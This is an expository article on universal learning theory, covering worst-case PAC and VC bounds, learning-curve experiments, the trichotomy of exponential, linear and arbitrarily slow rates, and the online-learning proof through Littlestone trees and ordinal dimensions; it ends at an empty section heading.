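# Universal Learning and the Three Possible Rates: Exponential, Linear and Arbitrarily Slow

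## Learning curves and worst-case guarantees

Universal learning theory is a branch of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from examples. It studies how fast a learning algorithm's error falls as the training data grow, when the source of the data stays the same. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues gave the theory its general form in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). They proved that, apart from trivial cases, yes-or-no classification without noise allows only three speeds: the error can fall exponentially in the number of examples, in proportion to one over that number, or so slowly that no speed can be guaranteed in advance.

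The PAC ("probably approximately correct") model is older than universal learning and is still the standard theory. It goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in 1984. A PAC guarantee covers the worst possible data source at each sample size. Universal learning began as a reaction to this focus on the worst case, but nearly all of its vocabulary comes from PAC theory.

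### The learning problem

The objects to classify come from a set X, the domain, which might be the real line or the set of all strings of 50 bits. Each object carries a label, 0 or 1. A probability distribution P over pairs (x, y) of object and label generates the data. The learner does not know P. It receives a training sample of n pairs, which are i.i.d. (independent draws from the same P), and outputs a classifier ĥₙ, a function from X to {0, 1}. The error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

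er(h) = P{(x, y) : h(x) ≠ y}.

Because the sample is random, the error of ĥₙ is random too, and the theory mostly works with its average over samples, E[er(ĥₙ)]. For one fixed P, the graph of this average against n is the learning curve. (In work on neural networks the term often means error against the number of optimization steps, as Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out. That is a different graph.)

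Any guarantee on the speed of learning requires some assumption about P, stated here in terms of a concept class H, which is a set of candidate classifiers. P is realizable when the infimum of er(h) over H is zero, meaning that H contains classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero, though perhaps none with error exactly zero. Suppose H consists of the thresholds that output 1 exactly when x ≥ t, and the true label is 1 exactly when x > 0. A threshold at t > 0 errs only when 0 < x < t, and the probability of that interval goes to zero as t does, so P is realizable. But if the point 0 and every interval (0, t) have positive probability, every threshold has positive error.

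The most familiar way to use H is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. An ERM rule outputs a classifier in H with the smallest empirical risk, which is the fraction of the n training examples that the classifier gets wrong. If P is realizable, then with probability one some member of H fits the whole sample, so ERM outputs a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training data. Usually many classifiers in H do this, and an ERM rule may output any of them.

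### Shattering and the VC dimension

H shatters a finite set of points if every assignment of 0s and 1s to those points agrees with some member of H. The VC dimension of H (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that H shatters, and it is infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

Each function in the class of intervals on the real line labels the points of some interval [a, b] with 1 and all other points with 0. These functions can label the points 1 and 2 in all four ways: [0, 3] contains both, [0, 1.5] only the first, [1.5, 3] only the second, and [5, 6] neither. They cannot label three points in every way, because an interval that contains the two outer points also contains the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. On ten points, they produce only 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

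This one number settles what PAC theory can promise in the realizable case. Write V for the VC dimension, let the learner be the best possible one, and measure it at each n by the realizable distribution on which it does worst. The resulting expected error is of order min(V/n, 1). So the uniform rate, meaning a bound with the same constants for every realizable distribution, is either linear (a constant over n) or does not exist, since the worst-case error of a class with infinite VC dimension never approaches zero. Antos and Lugosi (1997), in *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning*, give explicit constants. For n ≥ V − 1 the best worst-case error lies between

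(V − 1)/(2en) · (1 − 1/n) and V/n.

For intervals and 100 examples, that is between about 0.0018 and 0.02. The upper bound comes from a special predictor due to David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. For a rule that merely fits the training data, as ERM does, Antos and Lugosi cite a bound that is worse by a logarithmic factor, (2V ln(2n) + 4)/(n ln 2). For intervals and 100 examples, this gives a weak guarantee of 0.36.

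### Why the worst case moves

The standard argument for the lower bound uses a distribution that depends on the sample size n. It takes V points that H shatters, gives V − 1 of them probability 1/n each, and puts the remaining probability on the last point. It then labels each of the V − 1 light points by a fair coin toss. For every outcome of the tosses, some member of H matches the labels, so the distribution is realizable. A given light point is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, and a learner that has no example of it can only guess its label, so it is wrong with probability ½. Summing over the light points gives an expected error of at least (V − 1) · (1/n) · ½ · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is no smaller than the lower bound above. Since this is an average over the coin tosses, at least one fixed labelling gives an expected error at least this large.

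For infinite VC dimension, a cruder construction spreads the probability evenly over 2n shattered points, again with random labels. A sample of size n leaves at least half of these points unseen, so the expected error is at least 1/4, however large n is.

Both constructions use a different distribution for each n, because the light points have probability 1/n and the shattered set has 2n members. Antos and Lugosi point out that the "bad" distribution may change with n, so the lower bound does not rule out a learner whose error falls exponentially on every fixed distribution.

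The smallest example has two points, a and b. The label of a is always 0. The point b has probability ε and label 1, and the learner predicts 0 at b until b turns up in the sample. The chance that n draws all miss b is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case the error is ε, so the learning curve is

ε(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For any fixed ε, this error falls exponentially in n. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100 it is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The PAC model uses the largest error over all ε at a given n. This maximum occurs at ε = 1/(n + 1) and is close to 1/(en). At n = 100 it is 0.0037, more than a thousand times the error for ε = 0.1.

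| Probability ε of the point b | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00090 | 0.00037 |
| Largest over all ε | 0.035 | 0.0037 | 0.00037 |

Every row except the last is an exponential curve. The last row, their upper envelope, falls only tenfold when n grows tenfold, because a different ε attains it each time. A cleverer learner cannot avoid this. If the label of b could equally well be 0, predicting 1 at b only moves the error to the distribution where the label is 0, and tossing a coin halves the envelope but leaves its 1/n rate unchanged. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect outside classification, in the problem of setting a price from past buyers' valuations. The standard worst-case proofs there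 use sequences of distributions on just two values, and each of those distributions, held fixed, has an exponentially fast curve.

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, had already traced the pessimism of the VC bounds to assumptions hidden in them: the target is the hardest in the class, the distribution over objects is the hardest for that class, and the learner picks the classifier with the largest error among all those that fit the data. One could relax any of these and still let the distribution change with n. Bousquet and colleagues object to letting it change because engineers estimate a learning curve by training on larger and larger samples from one source and testing each classifier. To observe the PAC rate, engineers would have to repeat this for many sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size.

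The envelope is still useful. Someone with 100 examples who does not know ε cannot rule out an error of 0.0037, and the exponential curve is of little help because its speed depends on ε. The V/n bound requires no knowledge of P, but it does not predict the shape of the learning curve on a given problem.

### Cohn and Tesauro's measurements

*Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1990) measured the learning curves of small neural networks on four tasks. In "majority", the input is 50 bits and the correct output is 1 when more than half of them are 1. In "real-valued threshold", the input is 50 numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 when their sum exceeds 25. The other two tasks have 26 inputs, the last of which is a bit. The correct output is 1 when that bit differs from the majority of the first 25 inputs in one task, or from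 their threshold function in the other.

For the first pair, Cohn and Tesauro trained twenty networks with no hidden units at each sample size from 40 to 500 in steps of 20. The second pair needed three hidden units, and they did forty runs at each size from 40 to 1,000. They trained each network by back-propagation until it classified every training example correctly within a set margin, so each finished network was an empirical risk minimizer for its architecture. They then tested it on 2,048 new examples from the same uniform distribution. They discarded runs that failed to converge within 50,000 passes through the data: 3.8% for majority, 7.7% for real-valued threshold, and about 13% and 6% for the harder second pair.

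To tell an exponential curve from a 1/n curve, they fitted one straight line to the logarithm of the error and another to its reciprocal, then compared the r² of the two fits. The logarithm is linear in n when the error decays exponentially, and the reciprocal is linear when it decays as 1/n. They also generated artificial data by adding noise to the best-fitting curve, which showed how high an r² to expect if that curve were the true law.

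On the tasks with bits, an exponential fitted the learning curves better than 1/n did. For majority, the exponential fit had r² = 0.982, better than 40% of the artificial data sets, whereas the 1/n fit was better than only 6% of its own. When real numbers replaced the bits, 1/n fitted better (0.996 against 0.943 for the exponential). In the harder pair of tasks, the curves changed shape at about 200 examples, and Cohn and Tesauro fitted only the part beyond that. There, 1/n again fitted better on the real-valued task (0.997 against 0.959). The exponential fitted better on the task with bits (0.994 against 0.940), but the check against artificial data was inconclusive for that task, and part of the curve seemed to fall more slowly than a pure exponential.

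All the measured curves lay below the VC bounds. On the real-valued tasks they were lower by a modest constant factor, which Cohn and Tesauro took as evidence that worst-case bounds matter more for average performance than people had thought. On the tasks with binary inputs, the gap widened as n grew. The VC dimension does not explain this difference between majority and real-valued threshold, because a single-layer network with 50 inputs has VC dimension 51 on both tasks.

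The experiments cover four synthetic tasks, each under one input distribution, so they show only that the shapes can differ. In *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, Schuurmans (1997) proved that with a finite concept class, every learner that fits its data has an exponential curve on every realizable distribution, while for continuous classes no learner beats 1/n-type decay on all such distributions. Networks on bit strings can compute only finitely many functions, so the theorem agrees with the measurements.

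The finite-class argument does not quite explain these exponential curves, though, because the speed of the exponential it gives depends on the smallest positive error of any function in the class. For majority on 50 bits that error is 2⁻⁵⁰, since some threshold function differs from majority on exactly one of the 2⁵⁰ strings. The guarantee is therefore vacuous until n is around 10¹⁵, but Cohn and Tesauro saw their exponential at n between 40 and 500. Physicists had proposed another mechanism, a "gap" in which no function the network can compute has an error close to zero without being exactly zero. *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992), the fuller account of the experiments, reports no evidence of such a gap.

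## What a universal rate is

Each of Cohn and Tesauro's learning curves came from one fixed data distribution. A general theory of such curves needs a definition of learning speed that applies to every distribution but still lets each have its own curve. Bousquet and colleagues get this by letting the constants in a rate depend on the distribution.

### The definitions

A learner has a separate rule for each sample size n, and the rules for 100 and 101 examples need not resemble each other. A rate function R gives a number between 0 and 1 for each n and tends to zero as n grows. The main examples are e⁻ⁿ and 1/n. For a concept class H, the definitions are these:

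- H is *learnable at rate R* if there is a learner such that, for every realizable distribution P, there are constants C, c > 0 with E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ C·R(cn) for all n.
- H is *not learnable faster than R* if, for every learner, there are a realizable distribution P and constants C, c > 0 with E[er(ĥₙ)] ≥ C·R(cn) for infinitely many n.
- H has *optimal rate R* if it is learnable at rate R and not learnable faster than R.
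- H *requires arbitrarily slow rates* if, for every rate function R, it is not learnable faster than R.

For a linear rate the bound is C/(cn), so c can be absorbed into C. For an exponential rate it is C·e^(−cn), where c sets the speed of decay, and 2⁻ⁿ, e⁻ⁿ and e^(−n/1000) all count as the same rate. The bound must hold for all n, but since an error never exceeds 1, a large enough C covers any finite number of early sample sizes. A universal rate therefore describes how the learning curve falls in the long run, and it gives no bound on the error at, say, n = 500 unless C and c are known.

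A class that requires arbitrarily slow rates is still learnable in a weak sense, because some learner's error goes to zero on every realizable distribution. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) includes this convergence in the definition. But no rate can be guaranteed in advance. For example, R(n) = 1/ln ln n is about 0.38 at a million examples and still 0.18 at 10¹⁰⁰. Yet for any learner, some realizable distribution keeps the error above a constant multiple of R(n) at infinitely many n, and the same holds for any function that goes to zero more slowly. The bad distribution may depend on both the learner and R. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) cite an older result for learning with no restriction on the classifier, which states that for any learner and any positive numbers aₙ tending to zero, there is a single noisy distribution on which the error exceeds the lowest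 attainable error by at least aₙ at infinitely many n.

### Where "for every distribution" stands

The uniform rate of PAC theory and the universal rate use the same inequality, E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ C·R(cn). They differ only in the order of the quantifiers in front of it:

- Uniform: there are a learner and constants C, c such that, for every realizable P and every n, the inequality holds.
- Universal: there is a learner such that, for every realizable P, there are constants C, c such that, for every n, the inequality holds.

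The uniform version requires one pair of constants to work for all distributions, while the universal version allows each distribution its own pair. In the two-point problem of the previous section, where the learner does not know the label of b, the learning curve ε(1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−εn), so the constants C = 1 and c = ε give an exponential universal rate. No single pair works for every ε, because the maximum of ε(1 − ε)ⁿ over ε falls only as 1/n. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) states that for exponential rates the constants "may, and must, depend on the distribution".

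In both versions the learner is chosen before P. If it could be chosen after P, it could output the correct labelling without looking at any data, and every class would be trivially easy to learn. So a universal learner has to work without knowing P, although the constants in its error bound can depend on P.

*Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) refines the theory with a notion between uniform and universal rates. A function f that tends to zero is a "distribution-free tail" for H if some learner's expected error on every realizable distribution is at most f(n) for all sufficiently large n. The bound is the same for all distributions, and only the sample size at which it takes effect depends on the distribution P. In a variant closer to PAC learning, the paper calls that size the "kick-in time". In the two-point problem, e^(−√n) is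 a distribution-free tail. The bound e^(−εn) drops below it at n = 1/ε², which is 100 examples for ε = 0.1 and a million for ε = 0.001.

| Guarantee | Order of the quantifiers | What may depend on P |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate | learner, constants, P, n | nothing |
| Distribution-free tail | learner, bound f, P, starting size, n | the sample size from which the bound holds |
| Universal rate | learner, P, constants, n | the constants C and c |

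The rate also depends on which distributions "every P" covers. Antos and Lugosi assume that the true labelling belongs to the class. They consider the class of all functions on the real line that equal 1 on a finite set of points and 0 elsewhere. A learner that predicts 1 only at points it has already seen with label 1 has an exponential curve for every such labelling, although the class has infinite VC dimension. Realizability requires only that the class contain classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero, and under this looser condition the same class requires arbitrarily slow rates. A distribution can spread its probability over an infinite sequence of points with arbitrary labels. A function in the class can match the labels of the first k points, and the probability of the remaining points goes to zero as k grows, so the distribution is realizable. The learner then faces arbitrary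 labellings of an infinite sequence, and no rate holds for all of them.

### One distribution that stays hard

The lower bound has to hold only at infinitely many n, because a learner can have zero error at some sample sizes without being faster than other learners in any useful sense. In the two-point problem, suppose that when b is not in the sample, the learner guesses that its label is 0 if n is even and 1 if n is odd. If the true label is 1, the error is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ for even n and zero for odd n. If the true label is 0, it is the other way round. So no distribution gives this learner a positive error at every sample size. A lower bound at infinitely many n is still enough to rule out a faster rate. If the error is at least C/n at infinitely many n, no upper bound of the form C′/n² can hold for all n.

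The proof that no learner beats the exponential rate, which goes back to Schuurmans, shows how one fixed distribution can come out of an argument about each n separately. Take two distributions that both give probability ½ to a and ½ to b, and that differ only in the label of b. A sample of size n misses b with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Such a sample looks the same under both distributions, so whatever label the learner predicts at b is wrong for one of them. If a fair coin picks the distribution, the expected error is therefore at least

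2⁻ⁿ · ½ · ½ = 2^(−n−2),

where one factor of ½ is the probability of b and the other is the chance that the prediction is wrong. Hence at every n at least one of the two distributions has an error this large. There are infinitely many sample sizes and only two distributions, so one of the two is hard infinitely often.

This pigeonhole step fails with infinitely many candidate distributions, because a different distribution can be the hard one at each n. This happens in the standard PAC lower bound, where the light points have probability 1/n.

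Antos and Lugosi show that a slow rate averaged over randomly chosen distributions does not imply a slow rate for any one of them, even when the random choice does not depend on n. Each function in their class equals 1 at a single positive integer, the target, and 0 elsewhere. The data and the target are drawn from the same distribution, which has a slowly decaying tail. For every learner, the error averaged over targets is at least a constant divided by (n + 2)^(5/2). Yet for any fixed target of probability p, a learner that predicts 1 only at a target it has seen has error p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is exponential. At sample size n, the average comes mostly from targets with probability around 1/n or less, and those targets change as n grows.

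Antos and Lugosi therefore add a stability condition, requiring that for infinitely many n the largest error over all targets stays within a constant factor of the average error. Under this condition, for any fixed share below 100%, such as 99%, some single target has an error above that share of the average at infinitely many n.

The definition of "not learnable faster than R" lets C and c depend on the learner, so a series of ever better learners could push the constant towards zero. Bousquet and colleagues rule this out by showing that, for every learner, some realizable distribution gives an error at infinitely many n of at least 2^(−n−2) when the optimal rate is exponential, at least 1/(32n) when it is linear, and at least R(n)/40 when the class requires arbitrarily slow rates and R is any rate function. Hanneke and Moran's version of the definition accordingly fixes the constants of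 the lower bound before the learner is chosen.

### Finite classes

The simplest upper bound applies to every finite class, and empirical risk minimization achieves it. Let H be finite and P realizable, and let ε be the smallest positive error of any member of H. If every member has zero error, there is nothing to prove. The learner outputs any member of H that classifies all n examples correctly.

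Consider a classifier h in H with positive error. It is right on one random example with probability 1 − er(h), which is at most 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it is right on all n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most |H| such classifiers. By the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, the chance that any of them survives all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. If none survives, the learner outputs a classifier with error zero. If one does, the error is at most 1. Therefore

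E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H|e^(−εn).

This is an exponential rate with C = |H| and c = ε. Together with the lower bound above, this means e⁻ⁿ is the optimal rate for every finite class with at least three members.

With |H| = 1000 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1000 × 0.95ⁿ. At n = 100 it is 5.9, which is useless as a bound on a probability. It first falls below 1 at n = 135, and every 45 further examples divide it by about ten. It is 0.035 at n = 200 and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at n = 400.

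Shattering ten points takes 1,024 functions, so the VC dimension V of such a class is at most 9, and the uniform PAC bound V/n at 400 examples is at most 0.0225. That is much weaker than 10⁻⁶, but it holds for every ε. If the smallest positive error were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the exponential bound at n = 400 would be about 135, and it would take about 4,100 examples to bring it down to 10⁻⁶.

### The trichotomy

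Bousquet and colleagues' main theorem covers every concept class with at least three members, under a measurability condition that almost any class met in practice satisfies. Each such class has optimal rate e⁻ⁿ, has optimal rate 1/n, or requires arbitrarily slow rates. None of them has an optimal rate of 1/n², 1/√n or e^(−√n).

The rate for a class H depends on whether it has either of two kinds of infinite tree. A Littlestone tree is a binary tree of points from the domain X, with a branch for each label, 0 or 1. For every finite path from the root, some member of H agrees with the labels along it. A VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) meets the same condition, but each node holds a set of points and has a branch for every possible labelling of that set. The root has one point, each node at the next level has two, and so on, so H shatters larger and larger sets along each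 path.

| Infinite trees | Optimal rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | e⁻ⁿ | thresholds on the positive integers |
| An infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | thresholds on the real line |
| An infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | all functions from the positive integers to {0, 1} |

A class with an infinite VCL tree also has an infinite Littlestone tree, so the three rows cover every possibility without overlap. A Littlestone tree of depth d needs 2^d different functions, one for each path, so a finite class has no infinite Littlestone tree and falls in the first row.

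The theorem determines the shape of the learning curve but not the constants C and c. Half-spaces (classifiers that cut space in two with a flat boundary) have optimal rate 1/n in both two and a thousand dimensions, but the constant is far larger in a thousand.

Requiring H to have at least three members excludes two degenerate kinds of class that fit none of the three cases. If H contains a single classifier, the learner outputs it and has error zero with no data. If H consists of a classifier h and its opposite 1 − h, the two disagree at every point, so one labelled example is enough to tell which is right, and the error is zero from n = 1 on.

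If a class has three members, two of them must agree at one point and disagree at another. Otherwise every two members would be opposites, and the second and third, both opposite to the first, would be the same function. The point of agreement serves as a in the lower bound above, and the point of disagreement as b. A class of two classifiers that are not opposites is also such a pair, so its optimal rate is also e⁻ⁿ, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

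### Other uses of the name

Hanneke and Moran list "individual rates", "strong minimax rates" and "true sample complexity" among the names that earlier work used for universal rates. The phrase "universal learning" also has a second meaning, found in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017). That paper drops the assumption that objects are drawn independently from one distribution. Instead, they come from an arbitrary random process, an unknown target function labels them, and no concept class restricts that function. A learner is universally consistent under a given process if its long-run average loss goes to zero for every target function.

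Hanneke then asks whether a single learner can be universally consistent under every process where universal consistency is possible. One can if it is allowed to keep adjusting its predictor to the unlabelled objects it meets after training, but not if it must fix the predictor once training ends. These results establish the conditions under which the loss goes to zero, but they give no rates.

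## Online learning with finitely many mistakes

In the trichotomy, the classes with an exponential rate are those without an infinite Littlestone tree. These trees come from online learning, where the learner predicts one label at a time and an adversary chooses the examples, so no probability distribution is needed. In 1988, Nick Littlestone asked when a learner can keep its mistakes below a fixed number. Bousquet and colleagues required only that the learner make finitely many mistakes, and the learner they built is the main part of their method for exponential rates.

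### Deep trees and infinite trees

A Littlestone tree of depth d has d complete levels, and every finite path down it agrees with some member of H. The Littlestone dimension of H is the largest depth of such a tree. It is at least the VC dimension, because if H shatters d points, one can build a Littlestone tree of depth d by putting the first point at the root, the second at both nodes of the next level, and so on.

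A Littlestone tree may also have infinite depth. Each finite path must still agree with some member of H, but no member has to agree with an entire infinite path. For example, let H be the set of functions on the positive integers that equal 1 at finitely many points and 0 elsewhere, and put the number k at every node of level k. For any finite list of labels, some member of H agrees with it, so this is an infinite Littlestone tree, but no member agrees with the path on which every label is 1.

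A class can have trees of every finite depth without having an infinite one. One example is the class of thresholds on the positive integers, with t in {1, 2, 3, …}. Suppose the root of a tree is x. On the branch for label 1, x ≥ t, so t must be one of the numbers 1, …, x. Each further point in the tree splits a run of consecutive candidates for t into two shorter runs, a fact that *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) uses to analyse thresholds on finitely many points. Both sides of a complete tree must be equally deep, so it is best to halve the run each time, and s candidates allow ⌊log₂ s⌋ levels. The branch for label 0 leaves infinitely many candidates and sets no limit. The deepest tree with root x therefore has 1 + ⌊log₂ x⌋ levels, which is 4 for x = 8 and 20 for x = 1,000,000. The depths have no upper limit because x can be arbitrarily large, but no tree is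 infinite because its root limits its depth.

On the real line, t can be any real number. The root of the tree is ½, where label 1 means t ≤ ½ and label 0 means t > ½. The next point is ¼ on the branch for label 1 and ¾ on the branch for label 0, and each later point bisects the remaining interval in the same way. After n labels, the thresholds between 0 and 1 that agree with all of them fill an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ. This interval always contains infinitely many thresholds, so the bisection can continue forever and the tree is infinite.

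Both threshold classes have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone trees of every finite depth, so neither property can explain why their rates differ.

### The online game

The online game has infinitely many rounds. In round t:

- the adversary picks a point xₜ;
- the learner predicts its label;
- the adversary reveals the true label yₜ, which must leave at least one member of H that agrees with every label revealed so far.

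A sequence of examples that obeys the last rule is called realizable. H is online learnable if a single learner makes only finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence. The number of mistakes may vary between sequences, and it need not have a bound that holds for all of them.

The adversary does not have to choose a member of H in advance, as long as some member fits its labels after any finite number of rounds. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, illustrate this with the class of functions that equal 1 at exactly one positive integer. The adversary may answer 0 forever, although no member of the class is 0 everywhere. With the functions that equal 1 at finitely many points, the adversary can reveal any labels it likes. If it had to fix its target beforehand, a learner could list these countably many functions and move to the next one that fits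 after each mistake. It would reach the target after finitely many mistakes.

The stronger adversary is the right one for universal learning because a distribution can be realizable even if H contains no perfect classifier for it. As the sample grows, the member of H that fits it may keep changing, and perhaps no single member fits the whole infinite sequence. Even so, random data from a realizable distribution form a realizable sequence with probability one.

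Learning a fixed target has its own characterizations. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) settles the case where the number of mistakes may depend on both the target and the sequence. If the bound may depend only on the target, *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) shows that H is learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. Neither this condition nor online learnability in the changing-target game implies the other. The class of functions with finitely many 1s meets the condition, since each function alone is a class of dimension 0, but it has an infinite Littlestone tree.

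An example from Bousquet and colleagues shows that a learner can make finitely many mistakes without a bound that depends only on the correct classifier. The objects are finite sets of real numbers, and each real number y defines a classifier that labels a set 1 when the set contains y. The learner can predict 0 until it errs on some set S. At most |S| classifiers then remain, so it makes finitely many mistakes. But for any y, the adversary can start with an arbitrarily large set containing y. No mistake bound can therefore depend on y alone, and the class is not a countable union of the required kind.

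The theorem of Bousquet and colleagues about the online game is a dichotomy:

- If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes against every adversary.
- If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, some adversary forces every learner to err in every round.

So there is no class for which the worst an adversary can do is to force infinitely many mistakes that become rarer and rarer.

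### The proof of the dichotomy

If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, the adversary can force the learner to make a mistake in every round. It presents the point at the root, waits for the prediction, reveals the opposite label and moves down the branch for that label, then does the same at the next node. The rules allow this because, for every finite path, some member of H agrees with the labels.

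The learner's half of the proof uses a second game, between a player P_A for the adversary and a player P_L for the learner. In each round P_A names a point, and P_L then chooses a label for it. P_L wins as soon as no member of H agrees with all the labels chosen so far, and P_A wins if this never happens. A winning strategy for P_A is an infinite Littlestone tree, because it gives a next point for every finite list of labels P_L may have chosen, and some member of H fits each list.

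If P_L wins this game, she does so after finitely many rounds. Games with this property are called Gale-Stewart games, after the two mathematicians who proved in 1953 that one of the players always has a winning strategy. Suppose that P_L has no winning strategy from the current position. Then P_A can name a point x such that P_L still has no winning strategy whichever label she chooses, because if she could answer every x with a label that leads to a winning strategy, she would already have one. By naming such a point in every round, P_A keeps P_L from ever reaching a position in which she has won. Since P_L can only win after finitely many rounds, she never wins, so P_A has a winning strategy.

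Hence, if H has no infinite Littlestone tree, P_L has a winning strategy. The online learner uses it as follows:

1. It keeps a list of the examples on which it has erred, which is empty at the start. These are the rounds of the second game played so far.
2. For a new point x, it finds the label η that the winning strategy gives for x after this list, and predicts the opposite label, 1 − η.
3. If the prediction is right, the list stays as it is. If it is wrong, the true label is η, and the learner adds (x, η) to the list.

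Each mistake thus adds one round to the second game, and P_L follows her winning strategy in every round. If the learner made infinitely many mistakes, then after finitely many of them no member of H would agree with the list. But the list contains only true labels, and the rules of the online game require some member of H to agree with them. So the learner makes only finitely many mistakes.

The learner must not add to the game the examples that it predicts correctly. The true label of such an example is the one that the winning strategy did not choose, and the strategy is not guaranteed to win if the game continues with that label.

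For thresholds on the positive integers, P_L can win by always choosing the label that leaves fewer candidate thresholds. The table shows what the learner does when the true threshold is 6 and P_L chooses label 0 in a tie.

| Point | P_L's label | Prediction | True label | Thresholds left in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | all |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 40 |
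| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 to 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The learner makes five mistakes in total. It discards the information from the point 3, but it needs only the examples in its list. After its first mistake, at the point 100, it can make at most ⌊log₂ 100⌋ = 6 more, since each one at least halves the number of candidates. The adversary could have forced more mistakes by starting with a much larger point.

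### Ordinals as a count of steps

The Gale-Stewart theorem guarantees that P_L has a winning strategy but does not describe one. When H has finite Littlestone dimension d, Littlestone's argument provides an explicit one. For every point x, at least one of the two labels leaves a subclass of smaller dimension. Otherwise each label would leave a subclass with a tree of depth d, and joining the two trees under the root x would produce a tree of depth d + 1 for H. *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026) gives the same proof. P_L always chooses a label that lowers the dimension. The learner predicts the opposite label, so each mistake lowers the dimension and the learner makes at most d mistakes.

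If the trees have unbounded depth, the dimension is infinite and there seems to be nothing to lower. Bousquet and colleagues solve this by letting the dimension be an ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers: 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, the first ordinal after all the finite ones, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and so on. Every non-empty set of ordinals has a smallest member. A sequence of ordinals therefore cannot decrease forever, because its terms would have no smallest member.

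The ordinal Littlestone dimension comes from a rank for each finite Littlestone tree, which measures how much further the tree can grow. A tree that cannot grow by another level has rank 0. Any other tree T has

rank(T) = sup{rank(T′) + 1 : T′ extends T by one level},

where sup stands for the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every member of the set. The dimension of H is the rank of the empty tree. This definition works when H has no infinite Littlestone tree, and it gives the ordinary dimension whenever that is finite.

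For thresholds on the positive integers, a tree with only the root x can grow by ⌊log₂ x⌋ levels, so its rank is ⌊log₂ x⌋. The dimension is the smallest ordinal that is at least ⌊log₂ x⌋ + 1 for every x, which is ω. In the run shown in the table, the first mistake lowers the dimension from ω to 6, and the next four lower it to 5, 3, 2 and 1.

On all the integers, a root x leaves infinitely many thresholds on either side. Each side is essentially a copy of the class on the positive integers, which has dimension ω, so the root alone has rank ω and the class has dimension ω + 1. It now takes two mistakes to bound the number that remain. The first confines the threshold to one side of a point, and the second places it between two points.

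| Thresholds on | Ordinal dimension | What limits the number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| c − 1 points in a row (c thresholds) | ⌊log₂ c⌋ | the class itself, before play begins |
| the positive integers | ω | the first mistake |
| the integers | ω + 1 | the second mistake |
| the real line | none, since there is an infinite tree | nothing |

Larger ordinals work in the same way. Set theorists use them to measure how far a player is from victory, and *Transfinite game values in infinite chess* (Evans and Hamkins, 2013) explains them for chess on an infinite board. In a position of value ω with black to move, white can force mate in finitely many moves, but black's move determines how many, and black can make that number as large as it likes. If the value is ω + ω, black can set such a number twice, once at the start and again when the first number has run out.

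At every point x, some label lowers the dimension, even when the dimension is infinite. Restrict H to the hypotheses that give x each label, and let α be the smaller of the two resulting dimensions. Every tree on the side with dimension α has a counterpart of equal depth on the other side, and the counterparts can be chosen so that whenever a tree grows by a level, its counterpart does too. Joining each pair under x gives trees for H that can grow for at least as long as those on the smaller side. The root x alone therefore has rank at least α, and the dimension of H is larger than the rank of any single root, so the label that leaves dimension α lowers the dimension. The learner predicts the other label. Each mistake then lowers the dimension, which is an ordinal and can decrease only finitely many times, so the learner makes finitely many mistakes.

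Such a learner may be impossible to program. Kalociński and Steifer construct an online learnable class on the natural numbers whose members a program can list, but no program makes only finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence. They begin with a computable tree of binary strings that has only countably many infinite paths, at least one of them uncomputable. The class consists of the strings in the tree, each continued with zeros. The adversary can follow the uncomputable path. If a program made only finitely many mistakes along it, the program's predictions after the last mistake would give the rest of the path, so the path would be computable. When a program can list a class of finite Littlestone dimension, some program always learns the class with a uniform mistake bound. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that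 whether a class is online learnable is undecidable in general.

### Running the strategy on random data

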